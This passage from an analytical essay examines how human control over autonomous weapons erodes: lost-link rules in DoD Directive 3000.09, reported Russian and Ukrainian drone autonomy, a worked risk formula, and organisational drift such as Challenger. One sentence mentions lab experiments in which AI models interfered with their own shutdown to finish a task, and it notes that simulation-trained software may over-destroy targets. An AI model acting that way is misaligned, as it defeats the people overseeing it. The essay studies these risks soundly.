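This order doesn't always match the danger. A munition that destroys itself above a market may kill more people than one that finishes its attack on a tank in a field. The danger of finishing an attack also depends on when the pilot chose the target. If that was five seconds before the link failed, little will have changed, but if it was 20 minutes before, the tank's crew may have surrendered.

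The hypothetical munition at stage 2 falls between the third and fourth behaviours, because it selected the target itself and the operator only had a chance to object.

To isolate the effect of lost-link behaviour, suppose the munition would mistake a civilian vehicle for a target on 100 occasions. While the link works, the operator stops 80 percent of these mistaken attacks, as at stage 1. Any link failure happens before the munition has chosen a target.

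| Illustration only: assumed values | Link fails 10% of the time | Link fails 50% of the time | Link fails 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken strikes if the munition breaks off | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| Mistaken strikes if it keeps searching | 28 | 60 | 92 |

Under heavy jamming, a munition that breaks off its attack when it loses contact makes few mistakes, but it also abandons 90 percent of its attacks on real targets. This gives an army a strong reason to let it continue. The number of mistaken strikes then depends largely on the enemy's jamming.

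### Lost links in Directive 3000.09

The US directive on autonomy once had a rule for lost communications links. In 2012, the Department of Defense applied it to semi-autonomous weapons on, or part of, unmanned platforms such as drones. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. They had to be designed so that, if communications failed or deteriorated, the weapon "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" beyond those an authorised operator had already selected. It could still finish an attack on those targets.

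The rule didn't cover weapons that were autonomous from the start, and a weapon that failed the condition could still go to three senior officials for approval.

The 2023 version no longer contains that sentence. The Department of Defense now exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they are "without any modes of operation in which they are intended to function" as autonomous weapons. A drone programmed to find new targets after losing contact has such a mode, so it needs senior approval. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) also reads the new wording to mean that officials must review any weapon with an autonomous mode. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, does not mention the removed sentence when commenting on this passage.

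The explicit ban is therefore gone, but much of its effect survives for the weapons it covered. The department no longer instructs designers to plan for lost contact, though general duties partly replace that instruction. It now lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and requires designers to reduce the resulting unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". A weapon that can't complete an attack within the intended time and area must end it or get new input from an operator. But a jammed drone that is still within its permitted time and area could go on attacking without violating that requirement.

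The new version is clearer about switching targets. An operator may select a "specific target group", which the department now defines as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and not a model of tank. If the first tank drives into a barn, a semi-autonomous drone may attack another tank in the selected formation, but a drone that may attack any tank of that model is autonomous.

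Neither version has a special lost-link rule for supervised defensive weapons, such as guns that protect a base. The 2023 version makes their communications links more important because it lets some of them skip senior review even when they are not at the place they defend. Scharre points out that under the old rule, people beside the weapon could shut it down by hand. However, the department defines these weapons as ones whose operators can end an attack even after a failure, so on a strict reading, a remote gun that keeps firing after jammers have cut off its operator doesn't qualify.

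This wording may not last, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days.

### From a marked target to automatic recognition

The war in Ukraine has strained radio links more than any earlier war. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming, pilot error and technical faults were all important causes.

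One remedy was terminal guidance, which Ukrainian units began using in larger numbers in 2024. The pilot flies the drone towards a target and marks it on the screen. Software then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone to keep it in the centre, so the drone can still complete the attack if the link fails.

Manufacturers usually advertise modules that can guide a drone to its target over the last few hundred metres to about a kilometre. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, for example, describes its module as taking over for the last 500 metres. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers that distance in 20 seconds, during which a pilot without a link can't call off the attack.

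Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in March 2025 that guidance of this kind raised the success rate of attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At those rates, a crew would need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. These figures don't come from a controlled comparison with the same crews, targets and jamming, so the software may not account for the whole improvement. A large effect is still plausible, since the software helps at the point where links most often fail.

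Terminal guidance by itself doesn't make a drone an autonomous weapon, because a person picked the target. But if smoke hides a marked tank and a lorry drives out of the other side, the software may start following the lorry, switching targets without anyone intending it.

The next step was automatic recognition, in which software finds and labels vehicles or people in the video. By 2026, CSIS described this as routine in Ukraine. It can help a tired pilot notice a camouflaged gun, and the pilot still decides whether to attack if the drone must wait for confirmation. But a drone that can recognise a tank and steer into it has most of what it needs to attack alone, and removing the confirmation could be a small software change.

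In June 2025, few drones seemed to have taken that step. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, and some communication with that operator.

### The strikes on Russian air bases

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian air bases with drones hidden in lorries. One base was more than 4,000 km from Ukraine, but the lorries had parked close to the bases. Pilots controlled the drones through mobile phone networks.

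The SBU said it used 117 drones. When some lost their signal, the agency said, they switched to artificial intelligence, continued along a planned route, and detonated on reaching designated targets.

If that account is right, the AI was a fallback that finished attacks people had already planned. The public doesn't know how many drones used it or how many of those hit. The SBU had reasons to exaggerate. It claimed that the operation as a whole hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20.

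It is also unclear how specific the designated targets were. A drone ordered to hit one particular bomber would be finishing an attack, whereas one that could pick any bomber on the airfield would be selecting its own target, within tight limits. The risk to civilians would have been low in either case, because parked bombers are large, military, and unlikely to have civilians nearby.

### The V2U

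Russia's V2U loitering munition may go much further. Ukrainian military intelligence (HUR) first noticed it at an event in Kazan, Russia, in September 2024 and published details on 9 June 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) treated HUR's claims cautiously but said the drone would be a significant advance for Russia if they were true.

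The V2U has only one satellite navigation module. It appears to navigate by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. C-UAS Hub's *Ukraine Reveals AI-Guided Russian Drone Built with Foreign Components* reports HUR's finding that a pilot could also control it over the mobile phone network, through a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card.

CSIS (2026) concluded in April that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". It cited Ukrainian analysis of intercepted V2Us that lacked the parts needed for operator control but had computers powerful enough for AI. It also cited reports that the drones selected targets independently and coordinated in groups by recognising visual markings. The lack of operator-control parts seems to conflict with HUR's discovery of a modem, but Russia may have built different versions or fitted the modem only for some missions.

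CSIS has also written that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that receives a goal and works out everything else, including its route and how to strike. The V2U could lack that degree of autonomy and still be an autonomous weapon.

The missing radio parts are good evidence that nobody could have stopped those drones in flight, but weaker evidence that the drones chose their own targets. A drone without a radio could also fly to coordinates that a person entered before launch, so the case for independent target selection depends more on the software and on what witnesses saw.

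CSIS reports that the V2U has caused civilian casualties. The OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, mentions attacks on groups of people, including at markets. It is impossible to tell from damage at a market whether the software mistook the crowd for soldiers, whether its target profile included any group of people, or whether someone had chosen the place.

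Some mistakes in identifying targets would be unsurprising. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* describes recognising armoured vehicles and howitzers as very achievable for such a drone. But the Russian and Ukrainian armies also travel in civilian vehicles, which a drone would struggle to identify as military unless it saw soldiers getting in.

The V2U has no reliable public hit rate. iHLS, a technology news site, reports that Russia tests 20 to 50 of the drones a day and updates their software weekly. The evidence is thin, but if the report is right, a target profile that analysts extract from a captured drone could be out of date within a week.

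### Kyiv in late 2026

By the end of 2026, similar reports had appeared about Russia's long-range Shahed-type drones, which Russia calls Geran. In October, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) described drones that navigate using stored images of the ground, so jamming satellite signals affects them less.

Two months later, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, wrote that Kyiv had one electronic shield against satellite navigation and another against radio control. He said Russia therefore relied on autonomous guidance and was hitting the city "practically 'at random'". UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* quotes his post.

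A Financial Times report, summarised in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), quotes Beskrestnov as saying that after jamming, the standard program keeps looking for a target as long as the drone has fuel. He says a different program makes the drone strike anywhere. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026) also reports the second behaviour.

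The first program matches the loosest behaviour on the list, and only the weapon's fuel limits how long it can operate. The second drops a warhead on whatever part of the city is below. It isn't on the list because neither a person nor the machine chooses a target.

The attack of 2 December killed at least nine people in Kyiv and injured 49. It isn't clear how many of the drones had chosen their own targets. Much of the coverage relies on Beskrestnov, who knows Russian drones well but works for one side of the war. Articles that repeat his account don't independently confirm it.

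The 5 December issue of *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) draws on an investigation that traces Russia's work on these systems back to 2023. Some designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator, using small computers that cost about $100. The issue also reports an analyst's estimate that Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours. The analyst believes Russia was using the city to test and calibrate their guidance.

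### Does jamming force autonomy?

Armies can counter jamming without making their drones autonomous, though people often say they have no other choice. Fibre-optic drones are the clearest example. They unwind a thin glass cable that carries video and commands, so radio jamming can't break the link. Russia began using them in 2024, and both Russia and Ukraine now fly them in large numbers. The pilot keeps a clear picture until impact and can turn the drone away at the last moment.

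The cable limits how far the drone can fly and how much it can carry. Most of these drones reach about 10 to 20 km, though some reach 40 km or more. If a drone can lift 4 kg, and the cable and spool together weigh 120 grams per kilometre of cable, a 10 km cable leaves 2.8 kg for the warhead, a 20 km cable 1.6 kg, and a 30 km cable only 0.4 kg. The cable can also snag on trees, and enemy soldiers may be able to follow it back to the crew.

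Armies can also keep a link by switching frequencies, relaying the signal through a second drone, or attacking the jammer first. If the link still fails, they can let the drone finish an attack on a target the pilot has already marked, which doesn't require software that chooses targets.

None of this helps much over Kyiv, hundreds of kilometres from most Russian launch sites. Even there, jamming mainly creates a need for autonomous navigation. A drone that recognises the ground below can fly to a building a person chose, as cruise missiles have done for decades. Programming it to search for another target when it gets lost is a separate decision. Russia could instead have programmed it to crash in a field before reaching the city.

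The claim is most convincing for moving targets beyond the reach of a cable, such as a mobile rocket launcher 60 km behind the front. If jammers block every link, nobody can mark the launcher on a screen, and coordinates from an hour ago may be useless. An army must then give up the attack, use another weapon, or let the drone choose. Jamming makes the last option attractive without making it lawful or safe, and a commander who can't accept the risk to civilians can still choose one of the other two.

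A shortage of pilots, like jamming, is a reason to want autonomy. Armies with too few pilots would want drones that need less attention even if every radio worked perfectly.

### From an exception to a design

A weapon may be supervised whenever it has a link to its operator and continue alone only if the link fails, or it may be designed to work without a link, so that no operator is expected to intervene. Both designs can use the same recognition software, and an army can move from the first to the second without ever deciding to build a weapon that nobody supervises.

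Suppose hills keep blocking the signal to the invented munition, so an army lets it finish an attack without contact if the link fails in the last five seconds. Jammers spread, and the army extends the limit to 20 seconds. Then it lets a munition that has lost contact keep searching until its approved time runs out. Soon the link fails on nine flights out of ten, and commanders stop assigning an operator to every flight because the screens are mostly blank.

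Finally, an engineer points out that the radio costs money, drains the battery and helps the enemy locate the munition. Removing it changes only one flight in ten. Until then, the army could truthfully say the munition was designed as a supervised weapon with an emergency fallback, even though most flights were unsupervised.

A commander can also trigger the exception deliberately. If enemy equipment is tracking radio signals, the crew may switch off its transmitter to avoid being shelled. The munition detects only that contact has ended, so it follows the same program as it would under jamming.

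Under the 2023 directive, an American munition would need senior approval as soon as it had a mode for finding new targets on its own, even one meant for rare use. A large rise in jamming might require another review, but only if someone noticed that the link now fails on most flights and decided that this differs substantially from what officials assumed when they approved it.

The V2U may have changed in a similar way. HUR described a drone with a modem in June 2025, and ten months later CSIS described drones without the parts for operator control. But these could be two models that Russia developed at the same time, and the V2U's makers may have intended it to fly without an operator from the beginning.

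## How small loosenings combine

The effects of the separate limits multiply. This applies to the target profile and the operator's chance to stop an attack as well as to area and time.

### One formula for all the limits

A mission here means one flight by one munition. The expected number of mistaken strikes per mission is:

r × A × T × p × (1 − c × q)

The rate r is how many civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre per hour (0.05 in the example), A is the area and T is the time in hours. Multiplying the three gives the average number of vehicles that arrive. Multiplying that by p, the chance that the munition mistakes a vehicle for a target, gives the average number of mistaken attacks it begins. If c is the chance that the link works and q is the chance that the operator then stops the attack, 1 − c × q is the share of mistaken attacks that go through.

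At stage 1, on average, 0.25 vehicles arrive and the munition begins 0.005 mistaken attacks. The operator stops 80 percent of these, leaving 0.001. The value of c is 1 because the munition breaks off whenever it loses contact.

| Illustration only: assumed values | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of arrivals (r × A × T) | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1.27 |
| Chance of a mistake (p) | 2% | 3% | 4.5% |
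| Chance that the link works (c) | 100% | 80% | 65% |
| Chance that the operator then stops the attack (q) | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Mistaken attacks that go through (1 − c × q) | 20% | 52% | 74% |
| Expected mistaken strikes per mission | 0.001 | 0.0088 | 0.042 |
| Missions per mistaken strike | 1,000 | 114 | 24 |

Mistaken strikes become 42 times as frequent between stages 1 and 3, although no single factor grows fourfold. Area, time and the chance of a mistake each grow 2.25-fold, and the share of attacks that go through grows 3.7-fold.

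The number of missions grows too. An operator who launches all four munitions at stage 1, each over its own area, can expect 0.004 mistaken strikes. With sixteen munitions at stage 3, the operator can expect 0.67, about 170 times as many.

The formula leaves out civilians who were in the area from the start, which makes the results too low. It also assumes that every munition searches for its full time, which makes the results too high, because a munition that has already hit a tank can't go on to hit a bus.

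### When busy roads are also jammed

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the factors vary independently, which they often won't. Suppose half of the stage 3 missions take place over quiet farmland, where r is 0.02, p is 1.5 percent and the link works 90 percent of the time. The other half take place over a road near the front, where r is 0.08, p is 7.5 percent and the link works 40 percent of the time. The averages are the same as in the table, but the expected number of mistaken strikes rises from 0.042 to 0.066 per mission, and the missions over the road average about one mistaken strike for every eight missions.

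The error can also go the other way. If jamming is heaviest in places that civilians have already left, the formula exaggerates the danger.

Another mistake would be to measure q with the wrong test. An army might check its operators by adding pictures of ordinary buses to a training session. But the software's real mistakes may involve vehicles that also look like targets to people, such as a lorry carrying long pipes that resembles a rocket launcher. Operators would catch fewer of those mistakes.

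### How one limit weakens another

An operator can't stop an attack when the link is lost, so better operators help less when the link is unreliable. If the link always worked, raising q from 40 to 80 percent would cut mistaken strikes at stage 3 by two-thirds. If it worked 65 percent of the time, the same increase would cut them by about a third.

Losing contact can also leave the commander with outdated information about the area. Boulanin and colleagues list lost communications among the things that can stop users from observing where a weapon operates. If the munition's camera was the only one covering a road, the commander won't know that a school bus has turned onto it.

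The damage depends on what the munition does when it loses contact. If the stage 3 munition broke off whenever this happened before an attack, it would make roughly half as many mistaken strikes, about 0.022 per mission, but it would also abandon about a third of its attacks on real targets.

An operator who has to supervise more munitions can still stop an attack but is less likely to do so in time. In the earlier queue example, going from four munitions to sixteen raised the average wait from 4 seconds to 60. Boulanin and colleagues cite a much stricter staffing rule by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, which calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. Four munitions with one payload each would need nine people, and sixteen would need 33. That seems excessive for munitions that fly themselves, but the rule has a sound purpose, because when different people watch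 the targets, the surroundings and the machine, one of them may notice what the others miss.

A larger search area can also raise the chance of a mistake. The ICRC points out that a system that behaves predictably in one environment may not do so in another. A munition tested over open fields might rarely make mistakes there, but a wider search could take it over a builder's yard full of excavators, which it might mistake for targets.

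### Trading one limit for another

Loosening one limit while tightening another is often reasonable. For example, if a narrower target profile cuts p at stage 1 from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, a commander could expand the area from 10 km² to 40 km² and still expect 0.001 mistaken strikes per mission. At a 2019 workshop, Boulanin and colleagues had experts work through fictional uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, and concluded that no single combination of controls suits every situation.

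Tightening one limit in exchange for loosening another can sound fair but still increase the risk. For example, if an army shortens the search from 30 minutes to 20 and gives up the veto in return, the expected number of mistaken strikes more than triples, to 0.0033.

A trade can also outlast the reason for it. If the enemy starts using different vehicles and the army widens the profile again, p may return to 2 percent. Unless someone remembers why the area is 40 km², it will probably stay that size, and mistaken strikes will then be four times as frequent as before the trade.

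The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025 from the group of government experts that discusses autonomous weapons under the CCW, would allow a similar trade. Under it, states should ensure that people can deactivate these weapons in time "and/or" that the weapons can destroy or disable themselves. The "or" would let a state rely on a self-destruct timer instead of a stop command. At stage 1, that would raise the expected number of mistaken strikes from 0.001 to 0.005, and the army would have to cut the search from 30 minutes to 6 to undo the increase. The option still makes sense for a weapon that nobody can reach by radio, because a stop command would be useless.

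### What better sensors buy

Technology may improve while the limits loosen. If better sensors cut p at stage 3 from 4.5 percent to 0.45 percent, the munition makes about one mistaken strike every 237 missions instead of one every 24. That is still four times the stage 1 rate. To match stage 1, p would have to fall to about 0.1 percent.

However, the stage 3 munition also finds more real targets, because it searches more ground for longer. If real targets are scarce and spread evenly, it attacks about 5.3 times as many per mission as at stage 1. With the better sensors, it therefore makes about a fifth fewer mistakes per real target than the original munition. An army that needs to destroy a fixed number of rocket launchers might harm fewer civilians as a result, but an army that flies as many missions as before will harm more.

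The army could also put the better sensors on the stage 1 munition and leave every other setting alone. It would then make one mistaken strike in 10,000 missions, and about an eighth as many mistaken strikes per real target as at stage 3. But it would need about five times as many missions to find the same number of targets. Whether that is practical depends on the price of a munition and how urgently the army needs the targets destroyed. Either way, the looser limits at stage 3 cancel most of the safety that the better sensors could have added.

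### When a whole fleet fails at once

Suppose an army flies 1,000 missions at stage 1. If the munitions make mistakes independently, it should expect one mistaken strike, and the chance of more than five is only about 1 in 1,700. Now suppose the munitions never make individual mistakes, but their latest software update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault that makes every one of them hit something civilian. The average is still one mistaken strike, but the army has a 99.9% chance of seeing none and a 0.1% chance of seeing 1,000.

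The formula gives only the average, so it can't distinguish between these situations. Testing may not either. A thousand copies of the same software can all pass a test and then all fail in a situation it didn't cover.

A software update can change every weapon that receives it. The ICRC warned in 2019 that remote-controlled weapons could become autonomous "with just a software upgrade". An update could also spread a fault, or sabotage if an enemy gained access to the system that distributes updates. The ICRC also notes that people can deliberately trick machine learning systems. An enemy who finds a paint pattern that fools one munition can probably fool all the others that run the same software.

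Munitions may also share a communications link. Outages of Starlink, SpaceX's commercial satellite internet service, disrupted US Navy drone tests, according to SatNews. If the shared link fails at stage 1, every munition breaks off. If it fails at stage 3, they all keep searching and nobody can stop them, which raises the expected number of mistaken strikes from 0.042 to 0.057 per mission. The rise is modest only because the operators had been stopping just a quarter of the mistakes.

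### Limits that don't depend on the software

Some limits hold even if the software is faulty, an enemy has taken it over, or it is pursuing a goal that its designers didn't intend. A munition that flies at 100 km/h and carries fuel for 75 minutes can't travel more than about 125 km through still air. Sixteen munitions with one warhead each can make at most sixteen strikes. A mechanical timer could disconnect the detonator after 40 minutes without any signal from the computer. The backup that disables scattered mines when their batteries run out works on the same principle.

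Other limits work only if the software enforces them. The software has to check targets against a target list, compare the munition's position with a map and turn it back at the boundary, and act on a stop command sent by radio. A software fault could disable all three limits at once, so an army that counts them as three separate safeguards may have only one.

In 2019 the ICRC found that existing autonomous weapons generally ran on simple, rule-based software. For such weapons, an ordinary bug or a hacked update is a more likely problem than a wrong goal. But software that is rewarded in simulations for destroying vehicles may learn to destroy as many as possible, including some that nobody wanted it to attack. In laboratory experiments, some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown so that they could finish a task.

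Engineers can make a stop command less dependent on the main software by giving it a separate receiver that cuts power to the detonator. The command would then work even if the targeting program were faulty, but not if the signal were jammed. A mechanical timer would work in both cases.

However, physical limits don't distinguish between a tank and a bus, and the maximum harm they allow may be far above the expected harm. At stage 3, an operator's sixteen munitions make 0.67 mistaken strikes on average but could make sixteen. Nine hours of fuel hardly limits a munition that is supposed to search for one hour. Stopping a machine can also be dangerous. A munition still has to come down somewhere after its detonator is disconnected, and the ICRC gives the example of a self-driving car that halts on a busy highway.

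Physical limits are harder to loosen casually than software limits. Changing a time limit in a settings file may take seconds, while fitting a larger fuel tank takes an engineer, parts and probably a budget request.

### Weapons that change their own settings

A weapon might also loosen its own limits. Suppose a munition has searched for 20 minutes without finding a tank, and its software lowers the confidence threshold from 0.9 to 0.8. The December 2025 draft asks states to ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", including through machine learning during the mission.

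The word "significantly" leaves room for argument. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants at a January meeting objected to the word. A few also worried that AI systems are continuously updated, and wanted the text to say that changes must lead to new training and technical support. Small changes to several settings also add up. If a munition's search area, search time and chance of a mistake each rose by 10 percent, a state might call every change insignificant, but the expected number of mistaken strikes would rise by about a third.

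The draft also doesn't define "mission parameters". If the term covers the class of target but not the confidence threshold, the munition in the example could lower the threshold without violating the clause.

EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that the expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The clause seems to have survived in some form. In an automatic UN transcript from shortly before the adoption, Turkey says it understands paragraph 36(d) to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. On that reading, much depends on how broad the authorisation is. If a commander authorises any search area up to 40 km², a munition that expands its search from 10 km² to 40 km² hasn't modified its parameters.

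Engineers could enforce the clause partly through hardware, by storing the settings in memory that the targeting software can read but not change. The software then couldn't rewrite a 10 km² limit, though it could still fail to apply it.

The clause would help against a weapon that widens its own search or lowers its own threshold. But in the invented example, people chose the settings at all three stages, so the clause would not have prevented any of the changes that made mistaken strikes 42 times as frequent.

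## Why no single step looks like a breach

An officer could have given an honest reason for each change to the invented munition, and getting from stage 1 to stage 3 need not involve breaking any rule. The argument that the same can happen to real weapons has four premises:

1. The rules for autonomous weapons mostly contain words such as "appropriate" and "timely", without numbers.
2. People compare each change with the last setting and not with the first.
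3. Each change has a sound military reason.
4. Nobody has the job of adding the changes up.

If all four are true, human control can shrink greatly without anyone recognising a breach. Showing that this usually happens takes further evidence.

### Vague words still have clear cases

A commander required to keep "appropriate" control can't work out from that word whether 45 minutes of searching is too long. If 30 minutes was appropriate, 31 seems appropriate too, and nobody can name the minute at which this stops being true. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, yet someone who keeps removing grains ends up with a single grain, which isn't a heap.

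A vague word still has clear cases, even without a sharp boundary. One grain isn't a heap, and a munition that searches a crowded city for nine hours with no operator isn't under appropriate control. A lawyer who saw only the stage 3 settings might well object to them. Vague wording therefore hides a loosening only while people judge each change instead of the resulting settings.

Someone can also exploit an unclear boundary on purpose. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a child told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank and dips both feet in, then stands up, then wades about, and each time the parent must decide whether such a small change is worth a quarrel. Schelling calls this salami tactics, because the child takes the forbidden thing slice by slice. It works when each slice is too small to justify the trouble of resisting it.

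A state could use salami tactics on its treaty partners, or a defence ministry on its parliament. Schelling thought that differences in kind make better boundaries than differences in amount, so that "no gas" is easier to uphold than "only a little gas". By that reasoning, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be easier to defend than a rule against targeting too many kinds of vehicle. Salami tactics require someone with a plan, but an army can loosen human control just as far without anyone intending it.

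### Comparing each change with the last one

If the army reached the 42-fold increase in mistaken strikes in 20 equal steps, each step would raise the rate by about 21 percent. With 1,000 missions between steps, it should expect one mistaken strike in the period before the first step and 1.2 in the period after it. Even an honest officer who compared the two periods would not detect the increase.

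The best-known psychology experiments on whether people also stop noticing gradual change no longer provide good evidence. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) showed 76 people pictures of a jar that always held about $10 in pennies. In each of 16 rounds, participants approved or rejected an estimate of the amount. They earned 4 percent of every estimate they approved, but faced a $5 penalty if a random check found it more than 10 percent off.

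For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the others, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in round 11. The last six rounds were the same for everyone. People who had seen the gradual rise approved 52 percent of these inflated estimates, compared with 24 percent for people who had seen the jump.

Three more experiments produced similar results. In one, people who had seen the gradual rise later estimated that the jar held $11.14 on average, against $10.23 for the others, so their own judgement seemed to have shifted part of the way. In another, participants earned money only for judging correctly, and the approval rates were 19 percent for the gradual group and 3 percent for the others.

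In the first experiment, approval in the gradual group rose from 26 percent in round 11 to 61 percent in round 12, which is odd because the two estimates differed by only a cent. Gino and Bazerman suggested that participants may have become less sensitive to repeated violations, but by then this group had already watched the estimates climb for ten rounds.

In February 2025, Bazerman wrote that a direct replication of one representative study had not confirmed the original results, and that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". He was writing on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report on the data behind their joint work. He also reported that Gino had helped collect the data for all four studies and that he had never had access to the raw data. A Harvard investigation had concluded in 2023 that Gino committed research misconduct in other papers. Gino denies committing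 misconduct.

Related research is mixed on whether minor misconduct leads to serious misconduct. *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, a press release from the Association for Psychological Science, describes four experiments by David Welsh and colleagues in which minor cheating made people more likely to cheat seriously later. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis and colleagues, 2017) reports four bribery experiments in which participants were more likely to choose severe corruption when the chance came suddenly than when they had worked up to it. Both teams studied people's own misconduct, whereas an officer who approves a longer search is judging someone else's proposal and usually isn't doing anything dishonest.

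NASA, a real organisation, provides better evidence than the jars. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had expected no hot gas to reach the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They analysed the damage, concluded that the joint still had a safety margin, and approved further flights. When later flights caused more damage, they compared it with the damage earlier flights had survived.

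Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. She found that people had largely followed NASA's procedures and documented their decisions, though she had expected to find managers breaking rules to keep to a schedule. The standard had moved from "no damage" to "no worse than we have seen". The night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters objected because of the cold, but their managers overruled them. Some people still saw the danger despite the gradual change, but they had to argue against a long record of flights that had ended safely.

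### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

To protect the Kurds, the United States and its allies banned Iraqi aircraft from flying over northern Iraq in 1991. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling the area mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard.

Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, attributed the accident partly to "practical drift", which he defined as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Each unit adapts general rules to its own work and assumes the other units still follow the originals. This can work for years if the units rarely depend on one another.

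*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, traces several ways the helicopters came to operate outside the fighters' procedures. No allied aircraft was supposed to enter the zone before fighters had searched it. But the helicopters flew so often to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, that they received an official exception, and nobody told the fighter pilots about it.

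A radar aircraft directed the traffic, with one controller for flights on their way to the zone and another for flights inside it. The crews had stopped handing helicopters over from the first controller to the second, probably because the helicopters usually stayed near the border briefly and the handover seemed a waste of effort. On 14 April, the helicopters flew on towards Irbil, deep inside the zone, and the controller responsible for that airspace didn't know they were there.

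The helicopters also stayed on the radio frequency meant for flights outside the zone. Their radios lacked the fighters' anti-jamming mode, and the commander had heard this arrangement described as a safety measure. It could have worked only if the fighter pilots had known to change frequency and turn off the anti-jamming mode.

Each of these changes made some sense to the people who made it, but nobody was responsible for checking their combined effect. After its mission changed in 1991, the task force abolished the post that coordinated the helicopters with the air forces and did not arrange a replacement. Its commander often flew in the helicopters as a passenger and attended briefings for F-16 pilots, whose daily orders listed the helicopters' flights. He assumed that every squadron had this list, but the head of the F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get it, and the F-15 pilots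 had never seen it.

Six months before the shootdown, the helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking their radars onto them. They said they urgently needed to be able to talk to the fighters, and they got new radios after the shootdown.

The case fits the four premises imperfectly, because the F-15 pilots broke a clear rule. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the auditors of the US Congress, found that the pilots had failed to report an unidentified aircraft to the officer in charge on the radar plane, who could have stopped the attack. A week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order to break off an interception. Officials told GAO that the slow helicopters posed no threat and there had been no reason to hurry. Drift helps explain why there was so little to stop the pilots, though not why they hurried.

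Snook and Vaughan each began with a disaster and traced its causes. Many organisations bend their procedures without killing anyone, so we can't infer from these two cases how often drift does harm. But they are good evidence that drift can do harm among trained people with detailed rules.

### US drone strikes outside war zones

The rules for American drone strikes outside declared war zones have a longer public record than the settings of any autonomous weapon. Crews flew these drones by remote control, and people chose the targets. But the rules limited where and whom the crews could strike and specified who had to approve it, and presidents have both tightened and loosened all three restrictions.

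In the first known strike of this kind, in Yemen in November 2002, the CIA killed Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, an al-Qaeda suspect it had identified by name. By 2008, it was also attacking people in Pakistan whose names it didn't know, because their behaviour matched a pattern it associated with militants, such as armed men exercising at a suspected training camp. These attacks became known as signature strikes. The change resembles broadening a weapon's target profile, except that people did the matching. It has a similar weakness, because many men in that region carried rifles for other reasons.

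Four later changes came from the White House:

| Year and president | Whom US forces could target | Who approved strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, Obama | People who posed a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans | Senior officials in Washington, and the president in disputed cases |
| 2017, Trump | Members of targeted groups, including ordinary fighters | Commanders, within a plan for each country that the president had approved |
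| 2022, Biden | Members of terrorist groups approved for such strikes | The president |
| 2025, Trump | A wider range of people again | Commanders, generally without asking Washington each time |

The required level of certainty also changed. The New York Times reported in 2021 that some plans under the 2017 rules still required "near certainty" that a strike would not kill women or children, but only "reasonable certainty" for civilian men. Kokotakis (2023) explains that the 2022 policy required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. The Protection of Civilians in Conflict Caucus (2022), a group in Congress, welcomed reports that the policy had ended signature strikes.

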